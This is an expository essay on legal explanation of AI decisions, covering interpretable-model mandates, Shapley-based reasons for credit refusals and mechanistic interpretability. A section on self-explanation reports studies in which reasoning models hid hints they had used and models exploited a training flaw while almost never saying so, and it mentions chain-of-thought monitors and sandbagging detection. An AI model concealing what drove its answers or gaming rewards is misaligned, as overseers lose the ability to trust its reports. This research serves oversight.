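Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would let companies use black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) claims that most people who use machine learning never try an interpretable model, and either rule would force companies to do so.

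The stricter rule depends on what counts as equal performance and how hard a company must look for a readable model. A lender that doesn't want to publish its formula could make a half-hearted attempt at a readable model and report that it failed. CORELS can prove that it has found the best rule list for its training data, but it can't rule out a better scoresheet or additive model. A regulator would probably need to set a margin, say half a percentage point, and let outsiders try to match the lender's model on test data. Rudin acknowledges that building readable models takes expertise and that a mandate applied too broadly could discourage companies from taking part. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

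Garrett and Rudin (2023) would place a "substantial burden" on the government to justify using a black box in criminal cases. Their 2024 article describes a strong presumption that the government could overcome only with something like a compelling interest. National security might justify keeping parts of a model secret if independent researchers had vetted it. A clear advantage in performance might also be enough if the government could show why no interpretable model would do.

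None of the laws described earlier contains such a rule. The Dutch draft guidance comes closest. It tells companies to find out before deployment whether they can explain an opaque model's decisions, but it doesn't require them to look for a readable substitute. Even Rudin's stricter rule would allow a black box that clearly outperformed every readable model, and Garrett and Rudin accept that a defendant might then receive only a post-hoc explanation.

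## The view that attributions and counterfactuals give adequate reasons

Defenders of post-hoc explanations say a lender can meet its current legal duties without using an interpretable model or having anyone analyze how its network works internally. An applicant wants to know what counted against her, whether the lender made a mistake and what she could change, and a description of the network's layers wouldn't help her with any of these.

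### The case for leaving the model closed

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell designed their counterfactual explanations in 2017 to meet all three needs. An applicant who reads that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 learns which fact would have changed the decision and how far short she fell. She has grounds to complain if the lender recorded her income wrongly, and otherwise she knows what income to aim for. Fresz and colleagues point out that the lender still keeps the exact workings of its model secret. The Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation for CK, the woman refused a phone contract in Austria.

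A counterfactual is also easy to check. The lender can rerun the application with an income of £45,000, and if the model accepts it, the statement is true, however complicated the network is. D&B's remark to CK about "equal weighting" was too vague to test this way.

US creditors have a simpler argument. An adverse action notice needn't explain how or why a factor counted, so on this view the law requires only a correct list of the main factors, and the lender can keep the calculation behind it private. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) add in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its two circulars on complex models in 2025. This removed the warning that creditors must be able to validate post-hoc approximations, but creditors still have a duty to give accurate reasons.

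Defenders can also point out that when a loan officer gives "employment too short" as her reason, nobody asks how her brain produced the decision. She may be mistaken about her reasons, or lying, and a court can do little more than compare her decisions with each other. A lender can test a model's stated reason more directly, by rerunning the same application with a longer period of employment and seeing whether the decision changes. The comparison with people therefore supports accepting ordinary reasons for a model's decisions, but it also makes it harder to excuse a lender that never checked them.

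### From a score to a notice

Researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, published a method for deriving the reasons for a credit refusal from a model's output. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes how to compare the model's output for the refused applicant with its output for someone the bank would approve, and divide the difference among the facts in the refused applicant's file. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the method.

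The calculation uses log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of default. Higher log-odds mean a riskier applicant. If the model $f$ uses only two variables, the contribution of the first is

$$E_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{\big[f(x_1^D, x_2^D) - f(x_1^A, x_2^D)\big] + \big[f(x_1^D, x_2^A) - f(x_1^A, x_2^A)\big]\Big\}$$

where $D$ marks the declined applicant's values and $A$ the approved reference's. The first bracket is the effect of switching variable 1 while variable 2 stays at the declined applicant's value, and the second is the same switch with variable 2 at the reference's value. This is the Shapley value described earlier, with one reference applicant supplying every "absent" value. Researchers call it baseline Shapley, or B-Shap.

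Nair and colleagues tried it on a simulated credit-card business with ten variables, in which the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 25%. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%. Her notice comes about in five steps:

1. *Choose a reference.* The researchers used a profile built from the 75th percentile of each variable, with a risk of 1.6%. The gap between the applicant and this profile is 3.24 in log-odds.
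2. *Compute contributions.* The computer switches the variables from the reference's values to the applicant's in every possible order and averages each variable's effect. For ten variables it needs 1,024 runs of the model.
3. *Group related variables.* The ten become five groups, such as credit inquiries or late payments.
4. *Rank the groups.* The applicant's short credit history contributes 1.93, or 59% of the gap, and her recent credit inquiries 1.17, or 36%. Balances and credit use contribute almost nothing.
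5. *Map to reason codes.* The bank replaces each leading group with a standard phrase, such as "length of credit history".

A second applicant in the same example shows that grouping variables can change the notice. He had a risk of 85.8%, and three of the ten variables measured his late payments. Ranked individually, two of those three came first and second (1.85 and 1.71), ahead of his short credit history (1.57). A notice with two reasons would have named late payment twice and left out his credit history. When the three are grouped, late payments contribute 4.48 and credit history comes second.

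Without grouping, the computer also has to score people who can't exist. Switching this man's variables one at a time would produce a borrower with two accounts overdue in the last six months and none in the last twelve. The model's training data included no such person, so its output for him means little.

Nair and colleagues also think the bank should constrain the model before explaining its decisions. They trained their network so that more late payments could never lower the estimated risk. Without this property, even a perfectly faithful attribution could give an applicant an absurd reason. In their test, the constrained network was slightly more accurate than an unconstrained one on customers it hadn't seen.

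The last step has been tested least. Credit limit, balance and the share of the limit in use normally go into one group, because any two determine the third. If that group ranks first, the bank still has to decide whether to write that the balance is too high, the limit too low or the use too heavy. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, study language models both as translators, which receive a ranking made by an established method, and as explainers in their own right. A translator can make the letter clearer, but not more accurate than the ranking it receives.

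### Choosing the reference applicant

The first step can determine which reason ranks first, just as the choice of average can under the commentary on Regulation B. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.04 to the log-odds for each percentage point of available credit that a person uses, and subtracts 0.02 for each month of credit history. In a model that adds up its factors, each factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by the person's difference from the reference.

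| | Credit in use | Length of credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 60% | 60 months |
| Average applicant | 50% | 100 months |
| Average approved applicant | 30% | 110 months |
| Contribution against the average applicant | 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 | 0.02 × 40 = **0.8** |
| Contribution against the average approved applicant | 0.04 × 30 = **1.2** | 0.02 × 50 = 1.0 |

Her main problem is a short credit history when she is compared with the average applicant, but heavy use of credit when she is compared with the average approved applicant. The model and her file are the same in both rows, and both calculations are correct.

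In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the top reason for a refusal. (Sudjianto was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers.) They simulated credit records with a known risk formula, fitted a model, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs, comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. They chose the 50 either at random from everyone near the cut-off or by taking those whose files the model treated as most like the applicant's. Switching between these methods changed the top reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison mattered far more than errors in the model.

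In the most extreme case, the borrower had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average, so credit use contributed almost nothing (−0.07) and late payment contributed 1.87. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits. Compared with that group, credit use contributed the most, at 1.14, and late payment contributed only 0.61. Most changes were smaller. The data were simulated, so a real lender's figure could be higher or lower than 32%.

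Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law narrows the choice of reference. A notice explains why the lender refused somebody it might have approved, and it is partly meant to teach applicants where they fell short. Both points favour a reference near the approval boundary, and one of the two example methods in the commentary on Regulation B uses one. The profile in the Wells Fargo illustration was far from the boundary, with a risk of 1.6% when the cut-off was 25%. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly go further and set the reference at or near the best value of every variable, so an applicant learns how she differs from a nearly perfect borrower. But the argument for a reference near the boundary wouldn't settle which of Sudjianto and Burakov's two groups to use, because both were just inside it.

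Attributions can also mislead when factors work together, even if the reference is fixed. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 to each of the combined factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either unnamed factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

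Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone is not a general remedy, because it fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor is given any weight. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule to replace the Shapley ranking, and they find nothing in Regulation B on how to count joint effects.

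### Testing the tools on credit models

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation whose funders included JPMorgan Chase, worked with two Stanford professors on a large public test of commercial explanation tools. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, gave seven companies the same four credit models to explain and ran open-source tools themselves. The models ranged from a logistic regression, the traditional kind of scorecard, to a neural network that used hundreds of items from a credit report. The researchers trained them on a representative sample of real US credit files from 2009 to 2017.

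They scored the tools on three qualities: fidelity, consistency and usability. Fidelity is close to what this field also calls faithfulness, and they tested it for refusals in two ways. Other applicants with similar values on the features a tool identifies as behind a refusal should also tend to be refused. Improving those features should also lower the predicted risk more than improving random features or features closely correlated with them. Consistency is whether different tools identify the same features for the same model. Usability is whether the output helps someone do a task, such as helping an applicant improve her chances of approval.

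Some tools passed both fidelity tests, even on the complex models, while others did no better than picking features at random. Tools that did well or badly on the simple models tended to do the same on the complex ones, but the gap between the best and worst tools was wider on the complex models. No tool came first on every task. The purpose of the study was to compare capabilities, not to pick a winning product.

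The high-fidelity tools also mostly agreed with each other, while the low-fidelity tools were more likely to give conflicting answers. When the high-fidelity tools differed on complex models, it was largely because those models use several variables for the same fact. One tool might pick out 30-day mortgage arrears and another 60-day arrears. Once the researchers combined these into "mortgage delinquency", the tools agreed about as well as they did on simple models. Since lenders group variables before writing a notice, applicants would never see many of these disagreements.

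This is good evidence for part of the defenders' case, that a lender with a complex model can produce a list of features that affect the refusal. It is weaker evidence that the list contains the *principal* reasons, which the law requires. Nobody knew the right answers for these models, so Blattner and Spiess could show that a tool did better than random features but couldn't confirm that it had found the most important ones. They also couldn't test the final step of a notice, because the company that supplied the data had hidden the descriptions of some features. The results don't support a lender that bought a tool and never tested it, since some of the tools on sale were no better than chance.

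Later work has tended to compare methods without that kind of benchmark. *Unlocking the Black Box* (2025) applies SHAP and LIME to credit-risk models and concludes that lenders can feasibly use sophisticated models in a regulated business. It compares explainability under five headings: inherent interpretability, global explanations, local explanations, consistency and complexity. Faithfulness isn't one of them, and a method can give consistent explanations that are wrong.

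### Who chooses the explanation

Counterfactuals don't remove the lender's discretion, as the applicant in the table can show. Suppose she missed the cut-off by 0.4. She would have got the loan if she had used 50% of her credit instead of 60%, and also if her credit history had been 20 months longer. Both statements are true whichever reference applicant the lender prefers, but the lender decides which one to tell her. A lender worried about complaints from young borrowers could mention only credit use.

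One answer is to require the nearest counterfactual, the smallest change that would have led to approval. Nair and colleagues consider this the most favourable comparison for the applicant, though they warn that the boundary is itself an estimate and that a different reference for each customer is harder to explain. Somebody also has to decide whether ten points of credit use is a smaller change than 20 months of history, and the answer depends on how the two are scaled. Showing several counterfactuals avoids that decision, and so does letting the applicant ask about her options. *ReasonX* (2026) demonstrates a tool that first gives an applicant the rule behind her refusal and then, when she asks about her options, a contrasting case that would have succeeded.

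Some of the changes will be impossible. The first Wells Fargo applicant's main problem was her short credit history, which she can only fix by waiting. Changes can also interfere with each other. A borrower who takes a better-paid job to reach £45,000 starts again at zero months of employment, and the lender may count that against her. Fresz and colleagues note that most explanation methods aren't causal, so a counterfactual describes how the model would treat a different application, and only loosely what would happen if the applicant changed her circumstances.

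The lender could search only among facts the applicant can change, an option Nair and colleagues list. This would improve the advice but weaken the grounds for a complaint. It would have removed sex and mother tongue from the answer given to the Finnish man described earlier, and he needed both to allege discrimination. A lender that wants to serve both purposes has to give both kinds of counterfactual.

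It also matters who can run the model. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three people who made the 2017 proposal, describes counterfactuals, SHAP and LIME as too expensive or infeasible for many closed systems, because each explanation takes so many queries. By default, SHAP needs 500 and LIME 5,000. A lender can run that many queries on its own model, but an applicant or an outside auditor usually can't.

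Rawal and colleagues propose a different attribution method, which scores a fact by how much knowing it should change one's guess about the model's output. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, their method and SHAP both ranked blood glucose as the factor that most lowered the predicted risk. The patient's age, 30, lowered the risk according to their method but raised it according to SHAP. Both results can be right because the methods measure different things. But if a lender could choose between the methods, it could choose whether an applicant's age appears to have helped or hurt her.

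Bordt, Finck and colleagues centre their objection on this freedom in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). When a person disputes a decision, she and the company that explains it want different things. They argue that post-hoc explanations are ambiguous enough for the company to pick one that is difficult to contest. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, a lender could have changed the top reason for 32% of refused applicants by switching between two respectable comparison groups, without lying. Fresz and colleagues suggest running several methods as a check, but they add that there is no established way to resolve conflicts between them.

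This objection is stronger against attributions than against counterfactuals. A company can choose which counterfactuals to report, but each one is true or false, and a court with access to the model can find out which. An attribution, such as a contribution of 1.14, is correct only relative to a reference that somebody chose.

Defenders can reply that a lender could be required to fix its method, grouping and reference before it sees any applications, apply them to everyone and keep a record. That would prevent the worst abuse, which is tailoring the reason to the person complaining. But a lender could still try ten references on last year's refusals and adopt the one that makes an awkward factor appear least often in the reasons, so a supervisor would need to see the other nine as well.

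## The view that explanations should describe the model's internal mechanism

A lender that explains refusals with attributions can choose the reference applicant, and that choice can change which reason comes first. The steps by which its network turned an application into a refusal are the same however the lender explains the decision. Supporters of mechanistic explanation want to find those steps and report them.

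### Explaining one decision at a time

Most research on explaining AI follows what Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call a "divide-and-conquer" strategy. Researchers choose a method to suit one kind of person with one kind of question, such as a counterfactual for a refused applicant. Kästner and Crook accept that this can work for the applicant. They object that many such answers, even together, don't explain how the system works as a whole, so nobody can use them to predict what it will do with an unfamiliar input.

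Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. When people stuck a handwritten label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap that highlighted the label would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label more than the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

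Their claim that ordinary reliability testing couldn't have foreseen this failure seems too strong, because anyone who thought of the label could have tested it with a pen and a piece of paper. But somebody has to think of the label first, and there are far too many possible images to try them all. Knowing about the neurons gives a tester a reason to try labels.

Kästner and Crook also rely on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it. They think this calls for detailed knowledge of how the system is organised inside, but the wording requires less. A bank's staff could learn from test results that a credit model does badly with self-employed applicants, without knowing which part of the network is responsible. The argument is stronger for limitations that nobody has discovered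 yet.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation covers the neural network but not the software around it. A chatbot has a network that assigns probabilities to the next word, plus a program that picks a word and perhaps another that searches the web. At a lender, the network estimates each applicant's risk, and a separate rule refuses anyone whose risk is 0.5 or above. An explanation limited to the network can leave out what an applicant needs to know. If the lender's software rejects everyone under 21 before the network runs, a perfect account of the network won't explain why a 20-year-old was refused.

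*Ontic* means that the explanation refers to things that exist in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. The explanation has causes and effects, but the aether doesn't exist. The surrogate fitted earlier to the both-flags lender has a similar defect, since its weight of 0.5 for each flag doesn't correspond to anything in the network.

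A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. A correlation doesn't qualify, even if it allows prediction. Ice cream sales are higher on days with shark attacks, but neither causes the other. A general law doesn't qualify either. "Metals expand when heated" is true of a hot metal rod, but the mechanistic explanation for its expansion is that heat makes its atoms vibrate more and move further apart.

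The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), defines an explanation as *falsifiable* if it yields testable predictions. The earlier claim that one unit produces all of the both-flags lender's risk is falsifiable, because switching off the unit could disprove it.

The paper presents its definition as a way to mark out a field and says that other kinds of explanation can be useful. The definition therefore doesn't imply that a lender owes anyone a mechanistic explanation, but a court can use it to tell whether an expert who claims to have one really does.

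They also distinguish two meanings of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. If $s_i$ is the set of values that the explanation predicts at layer $i$, and $x_i$ is the set of values the network actually has there, then explanatory faithfulness requires

$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i$$

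for the range of inputs that the explanation covers. The two networks described earlier for the both-flags lender show the difference. For an applicant with both flags, both output 1, but the network that adds the flags reaches a 2 on the way there, and the one that compares "A missing" with "B missing" reaches a 0. Someone who described one network while the lender was running the other would be right about every yes-or-no applicant and wrong about the mechanism.

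A good explanation must do more than match every step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a complete record of the network's arithmetic for one input is always available. This record formally proves that the input leads to the output, but it is useless to a reader. The Court of Justice likewise didn't accept a description of every step. A mechanistic account has to compress those steps into something a person can follow, and its writer must decide what to leave out.

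### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers looking for a circuit first need parts they can interpret, and single neurons are seldom interpretable. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. A feature might stand for Texas, or for text in French. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, analysts who use this tool assume that the network stores its concepts in that form.

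Researchers can test what a component does by switching it off, which is called ablation, or by patching. In patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy the component's output from one run into the other. If the component does what they think it does, the network's final output should change in a way they can predict.

The curve detectors mentioned earlier show how thorough the checking can be. Chris Olah and his colleagues found neurons in an image classifier, InceptionV1, that seemed to respond to curves, and traced their connections back through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. As Kästner and Crook recount, the neurons might instead have been responding to a few particular curved objects, so the team tested them with artificial curves in different colours, both filled and unfilled. The neurons responded to them all. One of the researchers then used the team's description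 to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, which the description would probably have failed if it were wrong. However, it tested only how the classifier detects curves, which is a small part of deciding whether a photograph shows a husky.

The best-known circuit in a language model does explain a complete, if very simple, task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, continues a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word's position to another's. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads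 that does roughly this:

1. Some heads notice that "John" appears twice.
2. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
3. A last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

When the researchers kept the 26 heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with averages, the network retained 87% of the usual gap between its scores for the right name and the wrong one.

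Two further tests are more instructive for a court. In the first, the researchers switched off the name movers. The gap should have collapsed, but it shrank by only about 5% because other heads took over their function. An expert who relied on that test alone would have told the judge that the name movers hardly mattered. The second tested a prediction: if the network works by detecting a repeated name and choosing the other one, then mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that did so, and the network gave the wrong name the higher probability about 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. A heatmap of the original sentence would highlight some names, but it wouldn't lead an expert to try that test.

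The heads that took over also raise a more awkward possibility. An expert whose prediction fails can usually add a component to her account and say that this explains the failure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a criterion for such cases from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks a good explanation should be hard to vary. In their version, no small edit to the explanation $E$ should increase

$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

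where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the data observed so far and $k(E)$ is its complexity. Adding a backup component is justified if it accounts for more than it costs in complexity. In practice nobody has agreed how to measure the complexity of an explanation, so a judge would do better to ask whether the added component predicted anything new.

### Attribution graphs

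GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. The best-known attempt to trace a commercial model came from Anthropic in March 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents "attribution graphs" for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph covers one prompt and shows which features were active, which earlier features contributed to them and by how much, and how they led to the next word.

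The researchers first trained a replacement for some of the network's layers, made of about 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then ran a prompt, calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others, and made a graph of these effects, removing weak links and grouping similar features by hand. To test the graph, they altered the features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

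For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as a step towards its answer. A heatmap over the words would have looked the same if the model had instead memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

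Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the insights themselves, so a sceptical outsider might arrive at a lower figure. Even the successful graphs capture only part of what the model does. The replacement layers, used alone, predict the same next word as the real model only about half the time, and the researchers make up the difference with correction terms that nobody can interpret. The graphs also don't explain why each attention head attends to particular words, which was most of the explanation in the Mary and John example. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

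An attribution graph explains the model's response to a single prompt, so it shares the limitation Kästner and Crook criticized in methods that explain decisions one at a time. The same features recur across prompts, so in principle many graphs could be combined into an account of the whole model, but nobody has done this.

Researchers have since gone in different directions. In 2025, Anthropic helped to release open-source tools that let outsiders draw graphs for models whose weights are public. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models with nearly all their connections set to zero, and found much smaller circuits for simple tasks such as closing a quotation mark in computer code. Such models need far more computing power to train to the same ability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*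 (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they would put less effort into reverse-engineering whole networks and more into specific practical problems, using simpler methods where those work. A regulator shouldn't expect a complete account of a large model soon if one of the main teams pursuing it has scaled back that work.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

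A language model can explain itself in fluent English, which looks like a much easier way to get the same information. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude's explanation with its internal mechanism on a problem with a known answer. When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude answered 95. A graph of its computation shows two parallel paths. One estimates that the total is in the low nineties. The other adds only the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the total ends in 5. Together, these results give 95.

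When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and the texts Claude learned from presumably describe it. The arithmetic is correct, but the network didn't compute the answer that way. The Dutch data protection authority rejects self-explanations for essentially this reason. A heatmap wouldn't show which method the network used either, since both numbers matter in both methods.

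Claude gave that explanation after it had answered. Newer "reasoning" models write out their thinking first, and one might hope that this text is more faithful because the answer depends on it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, it had very probably used it. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Some hints involved misconduct, such as a message offering answers obtained through unauthorised access.

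| Model | Mentioned the hint, all types | Mentioned the hint, misconduct types |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 29% |

The models' reasoning was longer on average when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it, so length was not a sign of honesty. In another experiment, the researchers trained models that could score highly by exploiting a flaw in their training setting. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

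The percentages depend heavily on the hint. In a different set-up, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged a hint 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model that doesn't write out its reasoning first. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when a model could use a hint only by working through a complicated calculation, it nearly always wrote the calculation down. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that a monitor given the model's reasoning caught more misbehaviour than one given only its actions and final answers.

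These results are compatible. A model has to write out the steps it can't do internally, so its written reasoning is informative about difficult steps. But it can use a simple cue without mentioning it, and a lot of unlawful discrimination depends on simple cues. For example, a language model that reads loan files could base its decision partly on an applicant's name and then write a sensible explanation about her income.

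Researchers can also use interventions to test whether a model has any access to its own internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. That rate is too low for a company to rely on a model's self-reports when explaining a decision to a customer.

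### Medicine and credit

For one of the attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the case of a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The graph contains features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested a symptom of a different condition. A heatmap might have highlighted "pregnant" and the blood pressure reading, but a doctor would get more from knowing which diagnosis the model had reached, because she could agree or disagree with it. The example was hand-picked, though, and came from a general chatbot that no hospital was using to treat patients.

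Work on specialised medical models has mostly stopped short of tracing decisions. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) uses a sparse autoencoder to break down a network's representation of chest X-rays into features that a radiologist can name, and composes reports from them. It doesn't show how a network gets from those features to a diagnosis, so it wouldn't count as causal-mechanistic under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood relied largely on the fragments' length. If that holds up, researchers can test fragment length as a marker without using the network. Kästner and Crook had hoped for this kind of result, in which someone understands an opaque model well enough to rebuild it as a transparent one.

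Researchers have paid less attention to credit. Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services industry*, used patching to find the attention heads that matter when GPT-2 small labels statements as possible violations of fair lending law. They were studying a tool for compliance staff, using a very old model, and their results don't show how a network scores borrowers. Many lenders score borrowers with large collections of decision trees instead of neural networks. Every step in these trees is already a readable rule, but there are thousands of rules, which makes the decisions difficult to explain. Methods for finding features in a network's activations don't carry over to decision trees in any obvious way.

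### What supporters would ask of regulators

Sharkey and colleagues wrote their January 2025 review for a research funder, and its 29 authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and non-profits. They suggest several uses in regulation. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and an evaluator who can examine a model's internals might notice if it was deliberately doing badly on a test. The Act also requires those developers to report serious incidents. A company can record every input and internal state of an AI system, and could use those records to trace the features that led to an incident and watch for them afterwards. They also mention the right to an explanation under the GDPR, but claim only that understanding a model's internals could make the reasons for a decision easier to obtain.

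This list supports requests for access and records, but nothing on it would oblige a lender to publish a circuit. An auditor should be able to inspect the network's internals as well as query it, which Sharkey and colleagues think would help her find rare but serious errors. She can do this only if the company keeps the exact version of the model that made the decision, along with the inputs. A rule requiring this would cost companies little, and it would be useful even if nobody ever found a circuit, because an expert could use the same records to rerun the decision.

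Kästner and Crook go further, suggesting that it may be reasonable to demand "some degree of mechanistic explainability" before anyone adopts a technology whose effects are serious and hard to reverse. They answer the objection that the research is too slow to keep up with new models by arguing that delay could be useful, because it would give democratic politics time to react. The position is coherent, but with current methods this requirement would exclude practically every large network from the decisions it covered. A legislature that wanted that result could achieve it more directly with Rudin's rule.

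They otherwise make fairly modest claims for the research. They accept that it costs much more than running LIME and may be worth the money only when the stakes are high. They reject the worry that large networks are too complex to understand, because the same patterns recur many times within one network and an analyst needn't examine 175 billion parameters one by one. But they concede that understanding a network's internals won't let anyone predict all its effects once people start using it.

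Sharkey and colleagues concede that current methods are far from being able to prove mathematically that a large model will always behave in a certain way. They add that most research explains a single step of a model's output, while an AI agent may take thousands of steps. Interpretability has so far produced few tools that people use to make leading systems safer, and it often doesn't beat simpler methods. They also warn that companies can exaggerate the progress. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black box problem, a claim that Sharkey and colleagues call false.

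Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the whole enterprise depends on the conjecture that people can understand the concepts networks use, if someone explains them well enough. A network might instead rely on "alien concepts" that nobody can translate. They offer no argument that the conjecture is true and ask other researchers to try to prove it. A separate problem, which a later section discusses, is that two teams may produce incompatible accounts of the same network.

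### Who could use such an account

Supporters of this view mostly accept the objection that a refused applicant can't do anything with a diagram of features. But Kästner and Crook reply that laypeople's trust in technology often rests on the belief that someone understands it deeply. Few airline passengers could explain a jet engine, but they assume that engineers and safety inspectors can. Experts currently can't explain a large neural network in this way, and the applicant is worse off for it, even though she would never have read the explanation herself.

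EU law already provides a setting for explanations that only experts can use. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that withholds information from a customer as a trade secret must disclose it to an authority or court. A supervisor could then examine the model's mechanism and confirm that the short letter sent to the customer describes it accurately.

For many complaints, rerunning the application will be a cheaper check. The mechanism has an advantage when there is nothing to change and rerun. Suppose a lender's form doesn't ask about ethnicity, and a borrower suspects that the network infers it from her postcode, name and spending. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, give three tests for whether a pattern inside a network represents a property:

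- *Information.* The supervisor can predict applicants' ethnicity from the pattern.
- *Use.* Removing that information from the network makes it worse at its task.
- *Misrepresentation.* Copying the pattern from one applicant into another makes the network treat the second as having the first one's ethnicity.

A network could pass the first test without discriminating, because postcode and ethnicity are correlated and almost any record of an address carries some information about both. If it passes all three, the borrower has evidence that she couldn't have obtained from the application form. The lender's expert would probably answer that the pattern also carries information about income, and that income is what changed the decisions. To rebut that, the supervisor would have to repeat the tests on applicants with the same income.

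## The view that testing the system matters more than explaining it

The three views described so far disagree about what kind of explanation a company should give. Some doctors, lawyers and philosophers think regulators should first ask for evidence that the system works. They write mainly about medicine, where a hospital can compare a system's diagnoses with what patients later turn out to have.

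### The comparison with medicines

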